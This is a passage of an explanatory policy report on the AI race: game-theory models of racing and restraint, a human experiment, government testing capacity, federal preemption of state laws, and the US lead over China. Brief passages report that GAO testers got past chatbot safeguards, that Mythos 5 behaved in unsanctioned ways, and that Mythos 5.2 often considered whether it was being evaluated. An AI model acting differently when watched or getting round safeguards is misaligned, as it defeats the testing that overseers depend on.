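Gan took the main numbers (18 months, 75% and three companies) from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based them on judgment. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into research, then chose the value of *κ* that makes this an equilibrium. The model therefore shows how strong the contest must be if companies race that hard, but it cannot predict how hard they will race.

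A common rule still helps under a much lower estimate of the danger. If racing carries a 25% probability of catastrophe, the rule lowers it to 3.8%. How much of the race the contest for the prize explains depends on which cause Gan removes first. In the 75% case, removing the contest closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule if Gan does this first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each company count all the danger it creates. In the 25% case, the figures are 69% and 20%.

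If the chance that racing leads to catastrophe is below about 12%, companies would put more than half of their computing power into research even without a prize for speed, because they want profits sooner and ignore the losses they might cause others. Surveys of AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, though the questions were not specifically about a fast takeoff. Someone who accepts these figures would have less reason to blame the race on rivalry.

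### The number of rivals

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that the race is more dangerous when more companies take part. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. If more companies share the same total resources, each puts a larger part of its own into speed, so the industry develops AGI faster and less safely.

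When enough companies compete, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while they spend billions on building it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region", in which companies or states deploy a dangerous technology early even though they expect it to leave them worse off. That region grows as the catastrophe becomes more likely.

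These results seem to favour mergers, though the benefit depends on how many companies there are. In Gan's main scenario, going from five companies to four changes nothing, because companies put all the computing power they can into research in both cases. Going from three to two lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 53%. In another version, each additional company adds its own full amount of danger. Companies may then race less hard as their number grows, but the total risk still rose in every case Gan calculated, from one company to five.

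The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the number of companies. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources always bring AGI closer, but that they can also make it safer when there are few companies, because a company can then put resources into both speed and safety. A limit on chips could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry.

Competition can also improve safety where the risks are smaller. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies companies that build products on another company's model, such as travel agencies with a chatbot. Competition generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit. But Tsoy's analysis covers ordinary errors that the company itself pays for, such as bad advice, and excludes catastrophes.

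### When companies can respond to each other

In Gan's model, each company chooses one research share and keeps it, so it cannot reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival for speeding up. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies watch each other and can change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the leading company's capability stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

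A company's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and falls at rate *β* with its rival's. Pacing here means advancing at speed *g* instead of 1. If both companies pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), because the rival's slower progress makes up for part of the loss. A company that paces alone gives up the full (1 − *g*)*α*. The outcome depends on how these two costs compare with the "effective hazard", a single number for the danger of racing:

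- If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and lasting joint pacing is not.
- If it lies between the two costs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing forever is not.

In one of the paper's examples, *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, so the two costs are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which lies between them, so the companies could end up either both racing or both pacing. Both would be better off pacing, but a leader that slows down for a while against a rival that never does earns about 1.5% less than if it had kept racing. Each company's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If both expect restraint, they can sustain it without government enforcement.

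Restraint is also easier to begin early. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while its rival catches up, and then the two advance together. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety research, the leader would lose too much by waiting for safety to catch up, so it keeps racing.

This assumes companies can see each other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh also study the case where a company learns of its rival's new models only when the rival deploys them, after a delay *L*. A company that secretly races during the delay builds a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If *g* is 0.5 and the delay is six months, that lead equals three months of progress at full speed. The rival can start racing once it finds out, but the cheater keeps its head start.

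How much the delay matters depends on the size of the hazard. If the hazard is below the lower of the two costs, no amount of openness makes pacing an equilibrium. If it is above the higher cost, pacing can survive any delay. In between, pacing generally survives only if the delay is short enough. Racing remains an equilibrium whatever the delay.

Such delays exist in practice, as the unreleased models in METR's assessment of Anthropic show. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that external evaluators working inside a company could shorten them by reporting progress before deployment.

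*Racing to Ruin*, their earlier model, adds trust. It assumes that a company that stops development cannot start again, and that each company suspects its rival may be a type that never stops. Every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low, but two rational companies will very probably stop when it is high. At middling levels of trust, both outcomes are possible, and faster detection can do harm at first. Each company loses less by waiting, so it would rather see proof that its rival has stopped than stop first. Stopping early becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

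Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that ignorance is safer, but their model concerns different information. Their teams learn how strong their rivals are and then make a single choice, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's companies learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. Publishing how capable each company's models are could therefore intensify a race, while proof that a rival has slowed down could help to end one.

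### Where the models disagree

According to UChicago News, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one company credibly commits to moving more slowly and investing more in safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing down if the prize is large compared with the rest of a company's value, and by speeding up if it is small. Gan's main scenario lies exactly on the boundary between these cases, where a small slowdown has no effect on rivals.

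The models also differ on whether greater danger leads to restraint. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* finds that it makes pacing easier to sustain, while *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that it does not deter the race. The likely reason is that a company's choice depends on how it expects its rival to respond. If it expects the rival to slow down too, stopping removes the danger, so a greater danger is a stronger reason to stop. If it expects the rival to continue anyway, stopping gives up its chance to win without removing the danger.

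The optimistic results therefore depend on companies believing that the danger is large and that their rivals will respond to restraint. Gan's model and Fudenberg and Koh's model also leave out fixed costs, such as Anthropic's payments for computing power, which make a long slowdown harder to afford.

### People playing the race

An experiment can test whether people respond to a rival's restraint. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of volunteers play companies in a technology race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in their main analysis.

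In each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two shared the points if they were level. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

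Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices. Neither prediction held. The researchers then looked for other patterns in the data, so their remaining findings are more tentative.

The clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. The link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in a second analysis that allowed for differences between pairs, so part of it may come from some pairs being more reckless than others.

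The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe than players who were ahead. The difference was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it did not hold after rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe.

If people tend to copy their rivals, this supports Fudenberg and Koh's assumption that companies respond to each other, and means recklessness can spread as well as restraint. But the experiment did not test how people behave when a disaster would hit everyone, because a setback hurt only the winner. The players were also online volunteers with small sums at stake, not executives with investors and staff.

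*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game in larger groups, with up to five companies in a race. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily as the number of companies grew, and the patterns differed from model to model. Models that could recite the rules sometimes failed to keep track of the race or calculate their expected payoffs, and rewording the game could change their choices. The results therefore cannot settle whether more rivals make a race less safe.

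## What governments can see, test and enforce

Enforcing Gan's common rule would require someone to measure how much computing power each company puts into research and penalise any company that exceeded its share. No government does this today. The public bodies that come closest are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union's AI Office.

### Budgets and powers

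The US centre is a small division of the Commerce Department that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. It received $10 million in the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts this at about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

| | US centre | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Office |
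|---|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million | Part of the European Commission's budget |
| Basis in law | None yet; a bill is in Congress | None for compulsory testing | EU AI Act |
| Access to models | By agreement with the developer | By agreement with the developer | Can demand it for models on the EU market |
| Power over release | None | None | Can require a company to restrict or withdraw a model |

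Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. At that rate, it spends the US centre's annual budget about every seven hours and the British institute's every two and a half days. Testers do not have to train frontier models, so Anthropic's spending on safety research is a fairer comparison. If safety research took about 4% of the $8.95 billion the company spent on all computing in those six months, it cost about $360 million, roughly 70 times the US centre's budget for half a year.

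The think tank IFP estimated what the centre would need by converting its official tasks into staff, computing and programme costs. A minimal version that ran basic evaluations and wrote baseline standards would cost $26 million a year. The centre has about $15 million for 2026 by IFP's count, which includes part of a government loan. A bill by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte would write the centre into law, and a House committee advanced it in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill provides $20 million a year, though Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million.

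The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House pushed out Collin Burns four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute is now filling in.

The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers of the three. Under the AI Act of 2024, developers must notify the European Commission when a model's training passes a set amount of computation. Since August 2026 the office has also been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself and fine companies that refuse. But these powers apply to models that companies place on the European market, so they largely don't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

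Any government can test a released product without permission by posing as a customer. Investigators from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of the US Congress, did this in spring 2026 with Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. They got past each chatbot's safeguards in less than 12 hours and obtained information that could help someone plan an attack, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. The investigators ran too few trials to compare the products, and the public saw the results only in November, after the companies had released newer models. Such tests are cheap and independent, but they come after release and cannot cover models that only a company's staff can use.

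### Expertise without authority

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both the United States and China. The officials who can evaluate a frontier model are not the ones who can decide what happens to it.

In the United States, most of the expertise is at the Commerce Department's centre. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have all agreed to let it evaluate their models, but it can only make recommendations. The agencies with more authority have other main jobs. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates the defence of computer networks from the White House, has tried to take the lead on frontier AI. The National Security Agency (NSA) has more political influence and considerable AI expertise, but it is an intelligence agency and focuses mainly on how models can be used in hacking.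 Neither is obviously suited to judge whether a model could help make a biological weapon or escape its developer's control.

Nuclear risk is a partial exception. Since April 2024, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to see whether they could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The testers know the subject and have the necessary clearances, but their work covers only this danger.

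China has more control over release. Generative AI services must go through a filing system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also requires security assessments from developers of large language models. But this regulator specialises in online content, data and algorithms, while the institutes that study frontier risks, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, have no say over release. China's main safety body, CnAISDA, is a network of such institutes and does no testing itself. At their summit in May 2026, the two governments agreed to talk about AI safety. Asia Society expects little from the talks until each side has an institution that can both assess a model and make commitments about it. A common rule that included Chinese developers would also need such institutions.

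In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the Trump administration would move three senior officials from its AI testing centre to the White House, where they would answer to the science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters hope the centre will gain influence and perhaps money, while critics fear that officials will alter or play down findings that embarrass the industry. The critics have some reason for concern, because the centre had already stopped publishing its results.

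### From the June order to the secret framework

American governments have relied on voluntary testing since 2023, when the Biden White House obtained promises from leading developers to test their models before release. On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). The White House abandoned a draft executive order on AI later that month, and President Trump signed a final version on 2 June. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, describe a process with four steps:

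1. National-security agencies design classified tests of a model's hacking ability and set a threshold.
2. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before a wider release.
4. The developer first releases the model to "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government, and later to everyone else.

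The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. If testers found something alarming on day 29, the order would give them no power to hold the model back. It sets no penalties for companies that stay out, but Levi and colleagues warn that these companies may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

The agencies had until 1 August to work out the details. In the meantime, the government reviewed models informally. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) lists a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export-control order and a two-week restricted rollout of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. De Mooy found no published criteria or timelines for these reviews. In June, officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its evaluations while they carried out the order. Senator Budd's office (2026) raised these reports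 with the White House in a letter on 26 June.

According to an official cited in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the White House's AI framework was ready by the deadline. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. Leading companies agreed to the final version at the White House on 4 August, but the administration does not plan to publish it. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public does not know which models the framework covers, where the thresholds lie or who the trusted partners are. Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) points out that the large companies have read the rules, while most open-source developers have not seen them.

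Some details have leaked. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), citing Axios, reports that the framework exempts open-source models and limits how a company's employees can use a new model during the 30-day review. If this is right, the review could slow research a little as well as delay releases, because developers use their newest models to build the next ones.

The government has a reason to keep its tests secret, since they could reveal what its own hackers and defenders can do. De Mooy suggests publishing the thresholds and classifying only the tests. Export controls worked this way for decades. The encryption rules listed key lengths, so a company could see whether they applied to its product without knowing how the government assessed it.

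Press reports give a partial picture of what developers have submitted since August. Anthropic gave American testers access to Claude Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September. Later that month, US officials wanted to review Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna before the companies shared them with foreign testers. One official called this the policy for "every new frontier model" (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). No published results show what the American testers found or whether a company changed a model in response.

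### What access by consent means

Anthropic did not give Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before launch, the first time it had left the institute out of pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic also restricted the model, which has looser safeguards, to approved partners, so the institute could not sign up as an ordinary customer after launch. A British spokesperson said the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's release a week earlier.

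Anthropic has not explained its decision. The institute had recently published findings about unsanctioned behaviour by an earlier model, Mythos 5. There is no evidence that this influenced Anthropic, but a tester that needs the developer's consent has to worry about losing access to the next model if its results are unwelcome.

Three weeks later, the US Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from the British institute until American officials had tested them. The companies launched the models on 22 September, reportedly without the usual pre-release testing in Britain. British testers now seem to need Washington's agreement as well as the developer's.

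The US government also depends on the companies' consent, but it has more to offer or threaten them with than Britain does, because it is a large customer and controls exports. De Mooy thinks the companies cooperated over the summer because resisting would probably have been worse for them.

The institute did get access to Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, before release. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered whether it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and even full access would not solve this problem.

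### Unable or unwilling

A government may leave decisions to companies because it cannot make them itself or because it does not want to. Britain is closer to the first case. It has paid for expertise, but no law forces a developer to hand over a model. This inability is partly a choice, because Parliament could pass such a law.

The United States has more power than it has chosen to use. In June its officials used existing export law to cut off foreign users of Anthropic's best models, but that month's executive order ruled out licensing. The administration also has not said how it will monitor whether the six companies that signed September's White House accord keep their promises.

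Incapacity is also a real problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that Washington lacked the staff, mandate and technical capacity to foresee even predictable trends such as AI's growing demand for energy. It recommends that Congress give the centre more money and protect its mission from changes of government.

The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* defends the government's restraint on principle. It argues that voluntary commitments are more flexible than licensing because companies can adapt their controls and choose their own auditors. The Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, might still be able to punish a company that broke a public promise. But the Cato Institute thinks the Joint Commitment leaves unclear when the government may intervene and with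 what tools.

More money helps a government that wants to act, but it does little if officials keep the findings secret and have no plan to act on them. An unwilling government also loses the ability to regulate over time as experienced staff leave, and a later government that wants to regulate has to rebuild it first. That could soon be a problem in Washington, where Senator Maggie Hassan, the incoming chair of the Senate's homeland security committee, wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation quickly.

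### When a weak rule makes AI less safe

A government with little capacity might start with a mild rule for organisations it already supervises, such as hospitals and banks. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show how this could make AI less safe. In their model, a developer builds a general-purpose model and a specialist adapts it for one use, such as medical screening. In the simplest version, the developer brings safety to a level *b* at a cost of *b*², and the specialist raises it to *s* at a cost of (*s* − *b*)². The two companies share revenue equal to *s*, so safer products earn more.

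If the two companies split the revenue equally and there is no rule, each receives half of any extra revenue, so it adds safety until the next unit costs it one half. Each company adds 0.25, which gives the product a safety level of 0.5.

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist to reach a safety level of at least 0.4, when the product is already at 0.5. The developer can then spend nothing on safety, because it knows the specialist must still reach 0.4. The specialist complies because it can do all the safety work itself and still make a small profit. The developer saves money, and the product's safety falls to 0.4.

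| Rule | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

These figures follow from Laufer and colleagues' formulas. With rules for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more than they would without rules. They could not achieve this with a promise, because the specialist moves last and would gain by cutting back after the developer had paid for its part. A binding rule removes that incentive, which may be one reason some companies ask for regulation.

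The harmful effect occurs only when the rule applies to the specialist alone, both companies share the revenue and contribute to safety, and the standard is lower than the level they would have reached anyway. With an equal revenue split, standards between 0.375 and 0.5 cause this harm. The range is wider when the developer takes more of the revenue.

"Weak" in this model means a low standard. Laufer and colleagues assume that the regulator can measure safety and that companies always comply, so the model does not show what happens when a government sets a strict standard and cannot enforce it. It also leaves out direct sales to the public, which give real developers their own reason to invest in safety. Still, US federal policy somewhat resembles the risky case, since hospitals and banks answer to regulators while developers submit their models voluntarily.

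### Building capacity before regulating

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock propose that governments prepare to regulate without yet deciding how. Governments would build up their own testing, share information with allies, protect employees who disclose risks and require companies to report on their frontier systems. Officials would also be able to update legal definitions quickly, so that rules do not become obsolete.

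Their case rests on five assumptions:

- AI could transform society within about ten years.
- Its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, especially with sensible governance.
- Nobody yet knows how it will develop or how best to govern it.
- Its military uses mean that it will eventually need some governance.
- Competent institutions take so long to build that governments cannot wait for the uncertainty to clear.

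If these assumptions hold, preparation is cheap insurance. It costs taxpayers some money but places little burden on companies, and people who disagree about the danger can support it for different reasons. By contrast, strict rules written now might target the wrong risks or drive development to other countries.

Waiting to regulate leaves the decisions with the companies. Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate once the need is clear, but people may never agree on when that is. Last summer's incidents persuaded many AI workers that Washington should prepare for a slowdown, but did not persuade Trump. Temporary arrangements can also become permanent. De Mooy fears this will happen to the White House's secret reviews, which depend on officials' discretion instead of published rules.

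The objection is weaker against Winter and Bullock's full programme than against waiting in general, because the programme includes compulsory reporting and possibly compulsory testing. A government could adopt these measures without limiting how fast companies develop AI, and they would give its experts a right to information that funding alone does not provide. Britain spends about eight times as much on its institute as the United States spends on its centre, but it could not make Anthropic hand over Mythos 5.1.

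## Divided authority within and between countries

When several bodies share authority over AI, a limit that binds every developer needs the consent of all those bodies. An American law must pass the House and the Senate and get the president's signature, and a worldwide limit would need the agreement of at least Washington and Beijing. A rule for one state or country needs only one willing government, so divided authority also creates more places where regulation can start.

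A rough calculation shows how much these two effects can differ. If the House, the Senate and the president each had an independent 50% chance of supporting a limit, it would become law 12.5% of the time. If each of the 50 states had only an independent 5% chance of adopting a rule, at least one would do so 92% of the time (1 − 0.95^50). Real governments influence each other, so this is only an illustration, but it resembles what has happened. Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, while legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026, according to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026). California, New York and Illinois already have laws on frontier safety.

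### The December 2025 order and the courts

The Trump administration and much of the technology industry want preemption, in which national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress could do this by statute but has so far refused. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add a ban to the annual defence bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

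On 11 December 2025 President Trump instead issued an executive order that gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws and told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state laws in court. States with such laws would also lose access to part of a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, replied that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

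DeSantis was largely right. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the task force can't stop a state law until the Commerce Department refers the law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. The Justice Department set up the task force in January 2026, but the Commerce Department's review was still stalled in May, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the commission lacks that power. None of the administration's main attempts to override state AI laws in the past year was a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency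 Can Erase State AI* (2026).

The Justice Department joined a lawsuit against a Colorado law that required developers and users of "high-risk" AI to guard against discrimination in areas such as hiring and health care. Elon Musk's company xAI had filed the suit two weeks earlier, in April 2026. The department argued that the law itself forced companies to discriminate, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court ruled on a request to block it, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. In May, before any ruling, the state replaced the law with a narrower one. The governor already had reservations when he signed the original law in 2024, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026), so the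 lawsuit may only have hastened the change.

In February, the White House sent the leader of the Utah Senate a letter saying it was "categorically opposed" to a state bill that would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate after the letter. Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, later unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5% of the primary vote, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

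Federal pressure is only one reason state bills have become narrower. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that governors had vetoed or derailed earlier, broader bills because they thought the rules would burden the industry too much.

### What one state can impose on the whole country

A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere. If California makes the company publish a safety plan for that model, people in Texas can read the plan too. If a state's rule forces changes to the model itself, every customer gets the changed version unless the company builds a separate one. Few developers would leave California to avoid such a rule, because they would lose its customers, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure.

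The US Constitution limits how far a state's AI law can reach. It gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts have inferred that a state may not burden that trade too heavily, weighing the burden against the law's local benefits. In the Colorado case, xAI argued that the state was regulating conduct far beyond its borders, because the law covered any AI system that affected even one resident. California could probably defend a rule about training more easily than Colorado could, since much of the work happens in California.

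Companies can also appeal to free speech. Minnesota banned AI tools that turn pictures of real people into sexual images, with only one legislator voting against the bill. xAI sued three days before the ban took effect on 1 August, and the Justice Department backed the company (Constantin, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, 2026). A federal judge let the ban stand because the public interest favoured the state "steeply" (CBS News, *Minnesota's AI nudification ban can go into effect during Musk lawsuit*). An appeals court then temporarily blocked it (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). The ban has little to do with frontier research, but if even a narrow and popular law can be suspended, a state that tried to limit training could expect a court fight before its limit took effect.

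xAI sued California over a separate law on training data, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

A state would find it much harder to control the pace of research than to demand documents. If it capped training within its borders, companies could train in data centres elsewhere. It could instead ban the sale of models whose developers had exceeded a cap, which would also affect training done in other states. But that would give companies a stronger argument that the state was interfering with interstate trade.

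### The federal bills

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not from regulating how people use them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety plans and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation would have received $300 million over three years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

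Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In a letter, 203 state legislators warned that technology companies would use the freeze in court to get state laws struck down. Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). In Gan's main scenario, the whole takeoff period lasts half as long as the freeze would.

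The division of work among congressional committees caused further delay. A single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees, so Obernolte and Trahan split up the draft. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan put the safety rules in a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. It covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it would stop states from adding their own requirements on risk disclosure, audits and incident reporting.

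Trahan is now rewriting the bill. An outline from 19 November replaces that ban with "floor preemption", under which federal law sets a minimum and overrides only weaker state rules. A strict state could therefore still affect the pace of development by imposing tougher rules on companies that operate nationwide. Courts or officials would have to decide which rules count as stricter, which may be hard when, for example, one law requires faster incident reports and another more detailed ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a report that the new version would also require disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes.

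The industry's main argument for a single rule is cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how quickly businesses take up AI, and provides little evidence on whether state safety laws slow frontier research. The group's president also argues, more practically, that small companies may withdraw from a state whose rules they cannot afford to follow.

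Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes. If Trump vetoed it, they would be 31 votes short of the two thirds needed to override him in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

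Bills by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would limit speed directly by pausing work on systems trained with more than 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations, according to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Both bills are in committee. The FRONTIER Act has better prospects because it has had support from both parties, but it would require companies to document and check their work without limiting how fast they work.

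### The argument that slowing down hands the lead to China

Even a strict American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue. Trump relied on this point in September when he played down calls to slow AI development, saying that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". The full argument is that advanced AI will bring military and economic power and China will not slow down, so an American slowdown would let China take the lead.

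The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, in his essay calling for AI development to be paced, warned that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and asked Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The restrictions are meant to preserve the American lead, which would let the United States slow down for a while without falling behind.

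How long it can do so depends on the size of the lead. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, this is a rough guide to the American lead over China. It may understate the lead in research, since American developers have better models that they have not released. By some measures, though, Chinese models are already as capable as American ones.

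Suppose American and Chinese developers advance at the same pace, with the Americans *L* months ahead. If the Americans slow to a fraction *v* of that pace and the Chinese do not slow, the lead shrinks by 1 − *v* months every month and lasts *L* / (1 − *v*) months.

| American pace, compared with today | A four-month lead lasts | An eight-month lead lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 40 months | 80 months |
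| 75% | 16 months | 32 months |
| 50% | 8 months | 16 months |
| Complete pause | 4 months | 8 months |

A four-month lead would therefore allow a mild slowdown for years or a complete pause for one season, but not the kind of slowdown Gan recommends. In Gan's model, halving the share of computing power that goes to research delays arrival by about four months, which alone would use up the lead. The common rule takes 51 months longer than racing, so it would need China's participation.

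Chinese progress may depend on American progress, though the calculation assumes it does not. In September the FBI and two other US agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts at distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation and called distillation a common industry practice. It had given a similar answer to claims that the Chinese company Moonshot copied American models to build its Kimi K3, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. If Chinese companies rely heavily on distillation, an American slowdown would slow them too, and the American lead would last longer than the table suggests.

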